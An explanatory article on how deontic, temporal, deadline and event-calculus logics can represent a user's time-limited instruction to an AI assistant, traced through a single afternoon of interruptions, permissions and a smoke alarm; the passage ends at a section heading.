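# How formal logics represent a user's time-limited instructions to an AI agent

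## The instruction, and the concepts needed to write it down

A time-limited instruction is an order or request that binds someone until some later point, such as "Hold my calls until lunch." When a person gives one to an AI agent (software that acts on the person's behalf), the agent takes on a duty. It needs a record of what the duty covers, when it ends and what can lift it early. Formal logic offers several ways to write that record precisely enough for a program to work out, at any moment, what it may and may not do. Most of these tools are decades old. Georg Henrik von Wright made the logic of obligation a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, and Arthur Prior did much the same for the logic of time later that decade.

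A simple example shows the difficulties. Dana is working at home one afternoon, and an assistant on her phone and speakers handles her calls, deliveries and household alarms.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | Dana tells the assistant "don't interrupt me until 15:00" |
| 13:20 | A parcel notice arrives |
| 13:40 | Dana says "you can put my daughter's calls through" |
| 14:05 | The smoke alarm sounds |
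| 14:15 | Someone clears the alarm |
| 14:20 | A colleague says "she's free now, go ahead" |
| 14:30 | Dana says "I'm free" |

Most people in the assistant's place would manage without written rules. They would put the daughter through, shout about the smoke, go quiet again once the alarm stopped, treat the colleague with some suspicion, and wait until after 14:30 to mention the parcel. A program needs rules, and whatever form they take, they must specify what is forbidden at each moment, whether a given event ended the duty or only paused it, who had the authority to end it, and what the assistant owes Dana if it interrupts her anyway.

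### Obligatory, forbidden, permitted

A norm is a statement that some behaviour is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent, perhaps under conditions. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has an operator for each status: O p for "p is obligatory", F p for "p is forbidden" and P p for "p is permitted". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte define the other two from O. F p abbreviates O ¬p (it is obligatory that not p), and P p abbreviates ¬O ¬p (it is not obligatory that not p). If i stands for "the assistant interrupts Dana", her instruction at 13:00 makes F i, or equivalently O ¬i, true.

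Standard deontic logic, the usual benchmark system, adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that p brings q with it, then q is obligatory.
- Axiom D: O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is O p.

This logic is usually interpreted using possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might go, some of which are acceptable by the norms in force. O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true when p holds in at least one. Axiom D amounts to assuming that there is at least one acceptable world, because p cannot be both true and false in that world. The logic deliberately omits the axiom O p → p, under which whatever ought to happen does happen. People and programs break their obligations, so a logic with that axiom would be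 useless for an assistant that sometimes says things it shouldn't.

At 13:40, Dana's instructions produce a contradiction in this system. Let d be "the assistant puts the daughter's call through". A call put through is an interruption by definition, so d → i, and therefore ¬i → ¬d. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O ¬i implies O ¬d, which forbids putting the daughter's calls through. But Dana has just said P d, which abbreviates ¬O ¬d, the negation of O ¬d. Any human listener would reconcile Dana's two sentences without noticing a conflict.

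Part of the problem is that P d in this system means only that d is not prohibited, whereas Dana's sentence permits something that would otherwise be prohibited. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls this a strong permission and treats it as an exception to the prohibition. He rewrites the prohibition as a conditional and includes the negated exception in the condition, so "interruptions are forbidden" becomes "unless it is the daughter calling, interruptions are forbidden". A rule like this, whose conclusion no longer follows when a stated exception applies, is called a defeasible rule. This method handles only exceptions that somebody thought to state, and Dana did not mention smoke.

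At 14:05 the assistant surely ought to warn her. Warning her means interrupting her, so O i now holds alongside O ¬i, which contradicts axiom D. Deleting axiom D doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining principles still combine the two obligations into O(i ∧ ¬i), an obligation to do something self-contradictory. Everything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes obligatory, including reading out the parcel notice. McNamara and Van De Putte describe a parent who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch and whose child is choking. Everyone agrees that taking the child to the hospital takes priority, but standard deontic logic cannot express that one obligation outranks another.

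### Always, eventually, until

Standard deontic logic also has no clock. Two examples from *Governing Governance* (2017) show the gap: the norm "you should not murder" has no temporal element, while the norm that you should submit your paper before the deadline plainly does. A common repair is to borrow operators from temporal logic. In linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, time is a single line of separate moments. □p is true when p holds at every moment from now on, and ◇p when p holds at some moment, now or later. (Many authors write G and F for these two; the box and diamond leave F free for "forbidden".)

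Dana used the word "until", which is easy to formalise wrongly. The standard operator, strong until, makes p U q true when q holds at some moment, now or later, and p holds at every moment before that. *Temporal Logic*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Valentin Goranko and Antje Rumberg, uses it to formalise "I will keep trying until I succeed", so the formula is false if the speaker tries for ever and never succeeds. *Principles of Model Checking* (Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen, 2008) gives an abstract version of this example, in which an endless run of a's does not satisfy "a until b".

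For "until 15:00" this is harmless, because 15:00 always comes. Suppose instead that Dana says "don't interrupt me until I tell you I'm free", then goes out for the evening and forgets about it. Let r be "Dana says she is free". The assistant keeps silent all night, but ¬i U r is false because she never says it, so a checker built on that formula would report a breach. An assistant trying to make the formula true would have to get Dana to say she is free, and asking her is an interruption.

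Weak until drops the requirement that the awaited event occur. p W q is true when p U q is true or when p holds forever: (p U q) ∨ □p. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas for common requirements, avoids strong until's problem in another way. Its template for "P is false before R" requires P to stay false until R happens, but only if R ever happens. If R never happens, the template is too weak because it doesn't restrict P at all. The three candidates differ as follows when applied to Dana.

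| Course of events | ¬i U r | ◇r → (¬i U r) | ¬i W r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana says she is free; no interruption before that | true | true | true |
| Dana never says it; the assistant never interrupts | false | true | true |
| Dana never says it; the assistant interrupts | false | true | false |

The guarded formula is true in the bottom row because its condition is never met, so an assistant could pester Dana all night without violating it. An engineer who cares only about runs in which R occurs may want that, but Dana doesn't. Weak until matches her judgment in all three rows, but if she forgets to release the assistant, it must stay silent forever. Her actual instruction avoids this problem because it includes a clock time.

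### If the assistant interrupts anyway

Governatori argues against writing Dana's instruction as a purely temporal formula, with □ and W but no O, because a norm, unlike other constraints, can be broken without inconsistency. O ¬i ∧ i can be true and describes an ordinary lapse, whereas □¬i ∧ i is always false because it puts an interruption at a moment when there are none. This matters for any rule about what comes after a lapse, since a rule that begins "if □¬i and i, then..." never applies.

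Putting the O back brings an older puzzle with it, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Say that an assistant that has interrupted Dana ought to apologise (a), and that one that has kept quiet ought not to, since an apology out of nowhere is a nuisance in itself. Then the assistant interrupts her about the parcel:

1. O ¬i
2. O(¬i → ¬a)
3. i → O a
4. i

By axiom K, lines 1 and 2 give O ¬a. Lines 3 and 4 give O a, and axiom D does not allow both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the same derivation for a broken promise to a friend. All four sentences are sensible, and people live by similar sets every day, so the problem is in the logic. Logicians now almost universally accept that expressing an obligation that arises from violating another, as in line 3, takes more than O and the ordinary if-then.

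Governatori adds a correction that applies to line 3, which requires an apology after any interruption, including a call from the daughter at 13:50 that Dana had allowed. Dana presumably wants (F i ∧ i) → O a, which requires an apology if the agent interrupted while interrupting was forbidden. Governatori's own example is an invented privacy act that lets an organisation make up for illegally collecting personal data by destroying the data unread. Under a rule like line 3, an organisation that collected the data under a court order would also have to destroy it. He also reads the act as treating a breach followed by the prescribed remedy as lawful, though less good than no breach, and Dana can decide whether to treat an interruption followed by an apology the same way.

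### What stays the same between events

The formulas so far assume that the assistant knows, at 13:21, that Dana's request still stands, but in logic this has to be established explicitly. A fluent is a property whose truth can change as events happen, such as "Dana has asked for quiet". Rules for actions specify which fluents each action changes. In the textbook example from Brachman and Levesque (2003), dropping a fragile object breaks it. Such rules don't specify the many fluents that an action leaves unchanged.

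Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the resulting frame problem with a red object in a house. One rule gives the object's colour after it is painted, and another gives its position after it is moved. Suppose it is painted blue and then moved to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out that moving it changed the colour. The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which are sentences stating what each action does not change. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms. A household assistant with 200 kinds of event and 50 fluents would need nearly 10,000 of them, such as "the arrival of a parcel does not cancel Dana's request for quiet".

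Researchers replaced the list with a default, the common sense law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value until some event changes it. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) puts it as "Generally, things remain as they were". A default has exceptions (Shanahan's example is moving the object into a pot of paint), so it needs a logic in which new information can remove an old conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow that. Early attempts at such logics gave odd results on very simple stories, but Shanahan considers the technical problem more or less solved. The philosophers' version of the problem, how a machine could tell which of its beliefs to recheck after an event, is still in dispute.

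Inertia gives the right result for Dana's parcel without an extra rule. It also gives the right result for the colleague's remark, provided the rules don't list such a remark among the events that end the request. But it gives the wrong one at 15:00. If Dana had said nothing at 14:30, no one would speak and nothing would arrive at 15:00, so her request would by default stand into the evening. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to count the clock reaching 15:00 as an event that ends the request.

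### Keeping something up and getting something done

Dana wants a state of affairs to last, but many duties with deadlines require a single act instead. Governatori distinguishes maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every instant while they are in force, from achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once in that time. A passenger who has to keep a seat belt fastened until the plane stops has a maintenance obligation. A hospital patient who has to sign a discharge form before the end of her stay, an example from *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), has an achievement obligation.

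Achievement and maintenance obligations can look identical apart from their label. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) represents both as a requirement, a trigger and a deadline, with a label for the type. Dana's requirement is "no interruption", her trigger is what she said at 13:00, and her deadline is 15:00. If her instruction is mislabelled as an achievement obligation, one second without an interruption at 13:01 fulfils it, and the agent is then free to interrupt her before 15:00.

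They also fail at different times. The assistant can breach its duty at any moment before the duty ends, and staying silent afterwards doesn't undo the breach. It has fully succeeded only when the duty ends. The patient succeeds as soon as she signs, and fails only if the deadline passes before she does. Without a deadline, no one could ever point to a moment of failure, as in the GUCON paper's example of a doctor who must share a treatment once the lab results are ready.

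Governatori also found a problem with using □ for maintenance and ◇ for achievement, though the choice seems natural. The formula □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p, just as O p is equivalent to ¬P ¬p, so if □ represents O, then ◇ has to represent P. The formula ◇i would then mean both "the assistant may interrupt" and "the assistant must interrupt at some point".

### Four ways a duty stops binding

An override is an exception that defeats a norm in some circumstance without ending it. Dana creates one at 13:40. From then on, a call from her daughter goes through, but the parcel notice still has to wait.

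A suspension pauses a norm until the reason for the pause has gone. The smoke alarm fits this description from 14:05 to 14:15, though one could also read it as a second override. If the alarm suspends the whole duty of silence, Dana's instruction doesn't forbid mentioning the parcel at 14:10, but if it only creates an exception for warnings about smoke, the assistant still may not mention the parcel. Her instruction is unclear on this point. On either reading, the assistant must be silent again at 14:16, and Dana should not have to repeat herself. A program that recorded the alarm as the end of the duty would wrongly tell her about the parcel when she returned to her desk.

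A norm is revoked when someone entitled to withdraw it does so. The colleague at 14:20 lacks the power to do this, where power is the standing to create, change or end a norm by an act such as saying so. McNamara and Van De Putte, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example "You may park here for one hour". An authority can grant permission by saying this, but a passer-by, like the colleague, can only report a rule that already exists, and the report may be wrong. Dana's "I'm free" at 14:30 is also worded as a report, but most listeners would take it as a release because it comes from her, and the duty ends there. The assistant then has a permission, P i, but nothing Dana said obliges it to bring up the parcel at once.

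Expiry is the end of a norm because its stated time or condition has arrived. If Dana had said nothing at 14:30, the duty would have expired at 15:00, but what she said ended it early. The permission for her daughter's calls still holds, because Dana gave it no end time and never withdrew it. If she asks for quiet again at 16:00, the permission will carry over to the new duty by inertia, though she hasn't said whether she would want that.

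## Deadline logics: a duty that holds until a time

Dana's instruction fits on one line of linear temporal logic. Let q be "Dana asks for quiet until three", i "the assistant interrupts her", t "it is three o'clock" and r "Dana releases the assistant". Then:

□(q → (¬i W (t ∨ r)))

Whenever she asks, the assistant must not interrupt until three o'clock or until it is released from the duty, whichever comes first. The outer □ makes the rule cover tomorrow's request as well as today's.

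### Checking the formula minute by minute

A program can check weak until one moment at a time. If e stands for the end condition t ∨ r and X means "at the next moment", then ¬i W e is equivalent to e ∨ (¬i ∧ X(¬i W e)). If e holds now, the check is over. Otherwise there must be no interruption now, and the program repeats the test at the next moment. It only has to store whether it is still waiting.

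Suppose the assistant keeps quiet about the parcel, warns Dana about the smoke, and mentions the parcel at 14:31, as a sensible person would.

| Time | What happens | State of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Dana asks for quiet | waiting begins |
| 13:20 | The parcel notice arrives and the assistant stays silent | waiting |
| 13:40 | Dana allows her daughter's calls | waiting; no letter in the formula stands for this |
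| 14:05 | The assistant warns Dana about the smoke | false, because i is true and e is not |

The check ends there, because nothing that happens later can make the formula true again. The assistant has failed by doing the right thing.

The obvious repair is to write the exception into the formula. With s for "the smoke alarm is sounding", it becomes □(q → ((¬i ∨ s) W (t ∨ r))), which permits the warning. The alarm doesn't end the duty to stay silent, so at 14:16 the assistant has to be silent again without a reminder from Dana. This version also lets the assistant mention the parcel at 14:10, because it permits any interruption while s is true. To allow only the warning, s would have to mean "the interruption is a warning about smoke". The exception for Dana's daughter is harder to write because it starts at 13:40. It needs another letter for "Dana has allowed her daughter's calls" and a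 further rule to keep that letter true from one minute to the next.

Whether the duty ends at 14:20 depends on what r stands for. If r is "someone says Dana is free", the colleague's statement ends the duty. If r is "Dana says she is free", the duty continues. The logic allows either reading. At 14:30 r is true on both, so the parcel can be mentioned.

Three o'clock also has to be defined, because linear temporal logic has moments but no clock. *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) shows how to number the moments with past-time operators, and writes "φ until the time is m" as φ U time = m, where φ need not hold at m itself. If moments are one minute apart and 13:00 is moment 0, three o'clock is moment 120, and the assistant may speak at exactly 15:00. But moment 120 occurs only once, so if Dana made the same request the next day, weak until would keep the assistant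 silent for ever. To avoid this, t has to be a time of day rather than a numbered moment.

### What goes missing without the O

The formula classifies whole courses of events as good or bad, but it doesn't specify what the assistant owes Dana at a particular minute. Suppose the assistant announces the news about the parcel at 13:20. The formula is then false whether the assistant keeps quiet until three or interrupts every minute, although Dana would notice the difference. An assistant that chose its actions only to make the formula true would have no reason to keep quiet after its first mistake.

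The formula would also be true if the assistant owed Dana nothing and its speaker were broken. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum argue for using deontic logic where constraints are "soft", meaning that they are ideal but can be violated, and a request for quiet is such a constraint.

### A deadline operator with a mark for violations

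*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) addresses obligations with deadlines. The same four researchers discuss the design choices in a companion paper, *Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues). They use branching time, in which each moment has many possible futures, and add a proposition, Viol, that is true whenever the agent is in violation.

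The operator O(p ≤ δ) means that the agent must bring about p before δ becomes true. In the simpler of the companion paper's two definitions, it holds at a moment if every future from there meets this condition: if δ arrives and the agent has not yet brought about p, then Viol is true when δ arrives. With E for "in at least one future", and p for the agent's own act of bringing the thing about, this is:

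O(p ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬p U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

If Dana tells the assistant to order dinner before six, Viol is true at six in any future where it has not ordered by then. Whether it should still order dinner at ten past six is a separate choice. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is pointless to submit late, with a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the due date. They also ask whether a person has met an obligation to write a paper's introduction if a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. They decide that obligations are personal, so p has to be the agent's own act.

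All this concerns achievement obligations, and Dana's request is a maintenance obligation, so O(¬i ≤ t) would be the wrong formula for it. The same materials do give a suitable operator if rearranged:

¬E(¬e U (i ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬Viol))

There is no future in which the assistant interrupts before the end condition without a violation at that moment. This is a real improvement on the plain temporal formula. An interruption at 13:20 makes Viol true at 13:20, but the formula itself survives, so another interruption at 13:30 is another violation. (The smoke warning still counts as one unless the formula includes the exception.)

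An assistant with a broken speaker still counts as forbidden to interrupt, even if nobody asked it to be quiet, because the formula is true whenever there is no future in which the assistant interrupts. Dignum and colleagues found a matching flaw in their own operator, which treats an agent as obliged to do whatever it is going to do anyway. They attribute this to the simple definition, which guarantees a violation whenever the agent fails but doesn't guarantee that violations happen only then.

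Their stricter definition also requires that the deadline arrive in every future and that no violation occur before it does. If the agent acts in time, Viol stays false from then on, and if it doesn't, Viol stays true permanently after the deadline.

Both additions cause problems outside the simplest cases. If a duty exists only when its deadline is certain to arrive, then "don't interrupt me until I tell you I'm free" creates no duty, because Dana might never say it. Permanent verdicts also don't suit duties that repeat. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) points out that an earlier deadline logic of this kind could not handle rent, because it ruled out any violation once the agent had done the required act. Under that logic, a tenant who paid in January could never be in breach for February.

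Mellema and Dignum (Dignum also co-wrote both deadline papers) replace the single mark with a record of the agent, the norm, the time from which the conduct counted as a violation and the time of the breach. The record has separate versions for doing something forbidden and failing to do something required, and other norms can refer to it. In their example, dropping rubbish in a plaza violates one norm, the violation activates a second norm to pick it up within a few time steps, and missing that deadline brings a fine. If an assistant interrupted Dana once on Monday and twice on Tuesday, the interruptions would be recorded as three separate breaches.

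### Putting the clock into the norm

*Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) attaches an interval of clock time to each norm. F[0,119](i) forbids the action i at every step from 0 to 119, and O[0,119](i) requires it at least once in that span. Prohibitions are therefore always maintenance norms and obligations always achievement norms, so a norm doesn't need a separate label for its type, which could be wrong. The logic represents a course of events as a list of timestamped actions, with at most one action per step.

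The logic also has an operator for making amends, which can be written ▷. The formula N₁ ▷ N₂ is satisfied if N₁ is satisfied, or if N₁ is violated and N₂ is then satisfied, with N₂'s interval counted from the moment of violation. In the paper's running example of a home delivery, the customer must collect the goods at the door between three and five days after ordering or, failing that, fetch them from the post office within seven days of the missed-delivery notice.

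With one step per minute from 13:00, Dana's request is:

F[0,119](i) ▷ O[1,5](apologise)

If the assistant interrupts at 13:20, it violates the prohibition at minute 20, and an apology is due between minutes 21 and 25. An apology at 13:22 satisfies the whole norm, though Kharraz and colleagues suggest an index to record that this was only the second-best way to satisfy it. Chisholm's puzzle doesn't arise, because the assistant owes no apology until it has violated the prohibition.

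However, the definition counts only from the first violation, so an assistant that interrupts at 13:20, apologises at 13:22 and then interrupts every minute until 15:00 has satisfied the norm. The logic's conditional obligation, which has the form "do a within so many steps after b", doesn't close this loophole, because it also applies only to the first b.

The endpoints of an interval are fixed numbers, and no operator lets an event close the interval early. When Dana says at 14:30 that she is free, the prohibition still runs to minute 119, so mentioning the parcel at 14:31 is a breach. An interval may have gaps, so F[0,64]∪[76,119](i) describes a prohibition that pauses while the smoke alarm sounds, but whoever writes the formula at 13:00 would have to know when the alarm will sound.

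The permission for the daughter's calls, P[40,119](i), overlaps with the prohibition F[0,119](i). Kharraz and colleagues call such a pair a conflict, since the assistant can't use the permission without breaching the prohibition. They treat conflicts as faults in the specification and leave an algorithm for finding them to later work. Dana's second sentence was an exception to her first, but the logic can't rank the two. A designer could give the daughter's calls their own action name and forbid them only up to minute 39, but again that means rewriting the norm after Dana has spoken.

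The conditional prohibition triggered by the request measures its interval from the trigger. This suits "don't interrupt me for two hours", but it suits "until three" less well, because the length of that interval depends on when the user makes the request.

### Does temporal logic misjudge compliance?

The trouble so far has come from exceptions and endings. Governatori has a more basic complaint, which is that a natural translation of norms into linear temporal logic can approve conduct that is plainly illegal. His invented privacy act has three sections:

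1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before reading it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Let c be "there is a court order", p "the organisation collects personal information", x "it destroys that information unread" and m "it collects medical information". Governatori uses □ for prohibitions, which leaves ◇ for permissions. He also introduces an operator ⊗ for compensation. ¬p ⊗ x is true if p never happens, or if it happens at some moment and x happens then or later. The act becomes:

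- N1: ¬c → (¬p ⊗ x)
- N2: c → ◇p
- N3: □¬p → □¬m
- N4: ◇p → ◇m

Suppose an organisation never has a court order. On day one it collects both personal and medical information, and on day two it destroys the personal information unread. N1 is true because the destruction compensates for the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because its condition, that the organisation never collects personal information, is false. N4 is true because both kinds of collection happen. By these formulas, the organisation has complied with the act.

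It hasn't, because the ban on collecting medical information was in force all along. Destroying the personal information excused collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to collect it. Governatori put the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them said that collecting the medical information was illegal.

The fault is easiest to see in N3, which was supposed to mean that if personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection. It actually means that if personal collection never *happens*, medical collection never happens either, so breaking the first prohibition removes the second.

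Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that this shows only that "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen", which nobody should have expected it to. They sort the possible runs with three ordinary formulas:

- Fully compliant: □(c ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬m))
- Compliant after amends: ◇(¬c ∧ p) ∧ □((¬c ∧ p) → ◇x) ∧ □(¬c → ¬m)
- Violating: ◇(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬◇x)))

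Governatori's organisation falls in the last group, as it should, because it collected medical information without a court order.

Alechina and colleagues are correct that temporal logic can describe the right set of runs, and Governatori had already conceded this when he wrote that he had shown only that one particular formalisation fails. He also fairly objects that a person has to work out which runs are legal before writing formulas like theirs, so the logic does none of the legal reasoning. The reply's formulas replace "permitted to collect personal information" with "there is a court order". This substitution is easy in an act with three sections, but if a later amendment created another way to get permission, somebody would have to find and rewrite every formula that relied on the substitution.

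*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) similarly describes linear temporal logic as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms, partly because translating norms by hand can introduce mistakes.

Dana's sentence at 13:00 can't produce the paradox, because it is a single prohibition and contains no permissions. Her sentence at 13:40 is riskier. If it is translated as ◇d, where d means "the assistant puts the daughter's call through", it would be false on any afternoon when the daughter didn't ring. Writing it as an exception inside the prohibition, following Alechina and colleagues, avoids this.

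The paradox itself would appear if another rule depended on what the assistant was *permitted* to do. Suppose the household also had a rule that the doorbell must stay muted unless the assistant is permitted to interrupt. If that rule were encoded like N3, it would lapse as soon as the assistant interrupted Dana without permission, and the doorbell could then ring too.

### Taking on a new rule while running

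The assistant is already running when it receives the instruction at 13:00, so the formula has to be added while it runs. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a layer for this. The agent's ordinary program still proposes actions, but the layer allows only those that satisfy every temporal norm it holds. If no proposed action does, the layer substitutes any other action that the agent can perform and the norms allow, including an action called wait, which does nothing. If no action satisfies the norms, the agent stops.

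To make this quick to check, van Riemsdijk and colleagues rewrite each norm as rules about the present moment and the next one, with an extra proposition that means "still waiting". Dana's request would start the waiting. At each step after that, if neither three o'clock nor a release has come, the agent must not interrupt at the next step and the waiting continues. Their method leaves out norms that require something to happen eventually, which can't be checked one step at a time.

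Van Riemsdijk and colleagues then ask when an agent can be sure of complying. In their example, a patient's family has told a care-facility robot to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a physician has told it to hold a device as soon as asked. The family comes in just as the physician asks, so the robot cannot obey both. If it stops, it is "weakly" compliant, since every step it took before stopping was allowed, but it has followed neither instruction. Strong compliance requires that the agent never has to stop. They prove that any agent can strongly comply with norms that only forbid actions at the next step, because it can always wait.

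That works well for Dana's request taken alone. But if another rule requires the assistant to warn her when the smoke alarm sounds, and the designer has classified warnings as "interrupt", then an alarm at 14:05 makes the same action both required and forbidden. The assistant stops without telling her about the fire. The framework has no priorities to resolve the conflict, and it leaves the response to violations to another component.

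When the set of norms changes, the agent's next step complies with the new set, but the paper doesn't define how norms enter or leave it. Something else has to determine that Dana's "I'm free" removes a norm and that the colleague's remark doesn't. A designer would probably also want to restrict the substitute actions, because the definition lets the assistant order groceries instead when the layer blocks the parcel announcement at 13:20.

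### Whose duty, and who can change it

STIT logics, named after "sees to it that", also represent agents. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds obligations and step-by-step time to a STIT logic. In this logic, [a]φ is true when agent a's present action guarantees φ, whatever other agents do. Each agent also has its own obligation operator, and O_a φ is true when every action that is available to a and allowed by the norms would guarantee φ.

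This settles something that the letter i has blurred. If the assistant had to ensure that *nobody* disturbed Dana, every allowed action would have to guarantee that, and none can while a colleague is free to knock on the door. The duty can only concern the assistant's own interruptions. With a for the assistant, her request becomes:

□(q → ((O_a [a]¬i) W (t ∨ r)))

Here the obligation lasts until three, whereas in the plain temporal formula the silence did. If the assistant speaks out of turn at 13:20, O_a [a]¬i can still be true at 13:21. Rong and Ding give a similar example of a borrower who owes interest every year until repaying the principal. Their until is strong, but weak until can be defined from it. The formula still needs its exception for the smoke alarm, because their logic keeps axiom D, under which the assistant can't be obliged both to warn Dana and to keep quiet.

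The logic also includes a version of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's idea of power. Dana has the power to release the assistant if some action open to her would guarantee that the assistant no longer has the duty at the next moment. Under an axiom of the logic, what each agent ought to do now does not depend on what anyone does now, so a release at 14:30 takes effect one step later.

Rong and Ding acknowledge a weakness in this account, which describes what a person is physically able to bring about rather than what they have the legal power to bring about. The colleague is physically able to say "she's free now". They therefore offer another form, in which a specific act by a specific person is always followed by a specific change in duties. Such a rule would cover Dana's "I'm free" but not the colleague's remark.

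The modeler still has to supply that rule. Rong and Ding say that their logic does not explain why some actions are allowed and others forbidden, or how norms persist from one moment to the next. The formula for Dana's request requires the duty to last until three, but the logic does not explain how her words at 13:00 created the duty or what keeps it in force at 13:21.

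## The event calculus: duties that events start and end, and who may end them

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, can derive the duty at 13:21 from what Dana said at 13:00. A programmer lists which kinds of event start and end each fluent, the program logs events, and the axioms determine what is true at any time.

Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus*, use a version in which time is a series of whole numbers. It has four main predicates:

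- Happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f is true at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, f is true afterwards.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, f is false afterwards.

Leaving aside fluents that the modeller exempts from inertia, three axioms connect them:

1. Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t) → HoldsAt(f, t+1)
2. Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t) → ¬HoldsAt(f, t+1)
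3. HoldsAt(f, t) ∧ ¬∃e(Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)) → HoldsAt(f, t+1)

Axiom 3 is the law of inertia, and a matching axiom keeps false fluents false. To use axiom 3, the program must conclude that no terminating event happened. Programs usually do this through negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if they can't prove it, so an event missing from the log is assumed not to have happened.

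Conclusions can therefore change when a report of an event arrives late. Suppose Dana had said "I'm free" at 14:10 to a kitchen speaker that was offline until 14:25. At 14:20 the program would conclude that she still wanted quiet, and at 14:25 it would conclude that she had stopped wanting it at 14:10.

### The afternoon as a log of events

Dana's instructions and the alarm need six rules:

- Initiates(AskQuiet(Dana), Quiet, t)
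- Terminates(Clock(15:00), Quiet, t)
- Terminates(SayFree(Dana), Quiet, t)
- Initiates(AllowDaughter(Dana), DaughterAllowed, t)
- Initiates(AlarmStarts, Alarm, t)
- Terminates(AlarmStops, Alarm, t)

Fornara and Colombetti represent the clock with an event called Elapse, which happens at every time point. The table shows what holds one minute after each event.

| Time | Event | Quiet | DaughterAllowed | Alarm |
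|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Dana asks for quiet | true | false | false |
| 13:20 | A parcel notice arrives | true | false | false |
| 13:40 | Dana allows her daughter's calls | true | true | false |
| 14:05 | The smoke alarm sounds | true | true | true |
| 14:15 | Someone clears the alarm | true | true | false |
| 14:20 | The colleague says "go ahead" | true | true | false |
| 14:30 | Dana says "I'm free" | false | true | false |
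| 15:00 | The clock reaches three | false | true | false |

The parcel notice and the colleague's remark change nothing, because they appear in no rule. The arrival of three o'clock terminates a fluent that is already false, which is harmless. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt give the example that losing your wallet terminates the fluent "being rich", even though you may not have been rich when you lost it.

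### Pausing the duty without ending it

Quiet stays true throughout the alarm, so something else has to permit the assistant to warn Dana about the smoke. The rule Terminates(AlarmStarts, Quiet, t) would permit the warning, but nothing would make Quiet true again at 14:15.

Adding Initiates(AlarmStops, Quiet, t) makes things worse, because if burnt toast set off the alarm at breakfast, the assistant would have a duty to stay quiet once it stopped, even though nobody had asked for silence. The programmer could add a fluent that records whether Quiet was true when the alarm began, but Dana's release and the clock would each have to clear it too, in case the duty ended while the alarm was sounding.

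It is simpler to leave Quiet alone and define what is forbidden from the present state of things. Artikis and Pitt define permissions and obligations this way in their model of a committee vote, where the chair must declare a motion carried if voting has closed and the votes in favour outnumber those against. They don't use the method for suspension, but it adapts easily. For any message m:

HoldsAt(Forbidden(m), t) ← HoldsAt(Quiet, t) ∧ ¬HoldsAt(Alarm, t)

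The program recomputes Forbidden(m) at each moment, and no event starts or ends it directly. The prohibition therefore lapses when the alarm sounds and returns when someone clears the alarm. If three o'clock came during the alarm, Quiet would end then, and the prohibition wouldn't return.

This rule suspends the whole duty. For the narrower reading, in which the alarm excuses only warnings about smoke, the condition becomes ¬HoldsAt(Exempt(m), t). Smoke warnings are exempt while Alarm is true, and the daughter's calls are exempt while DaughterAllowed is true. The three encodings disagree about whether the assistant may mention the parcel:

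| Effect of the alarm | 14:06 | 14:16 | 14:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It terminates Quiet | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| It suspends the whole duty | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| It exempts smoke warnings only | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

All three merely permit the smoke warning. If the assistant *must* warn Dana, it needs a separate rule that makes the warning obligatory while Alarm is true.

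### Obligations with their own start and end

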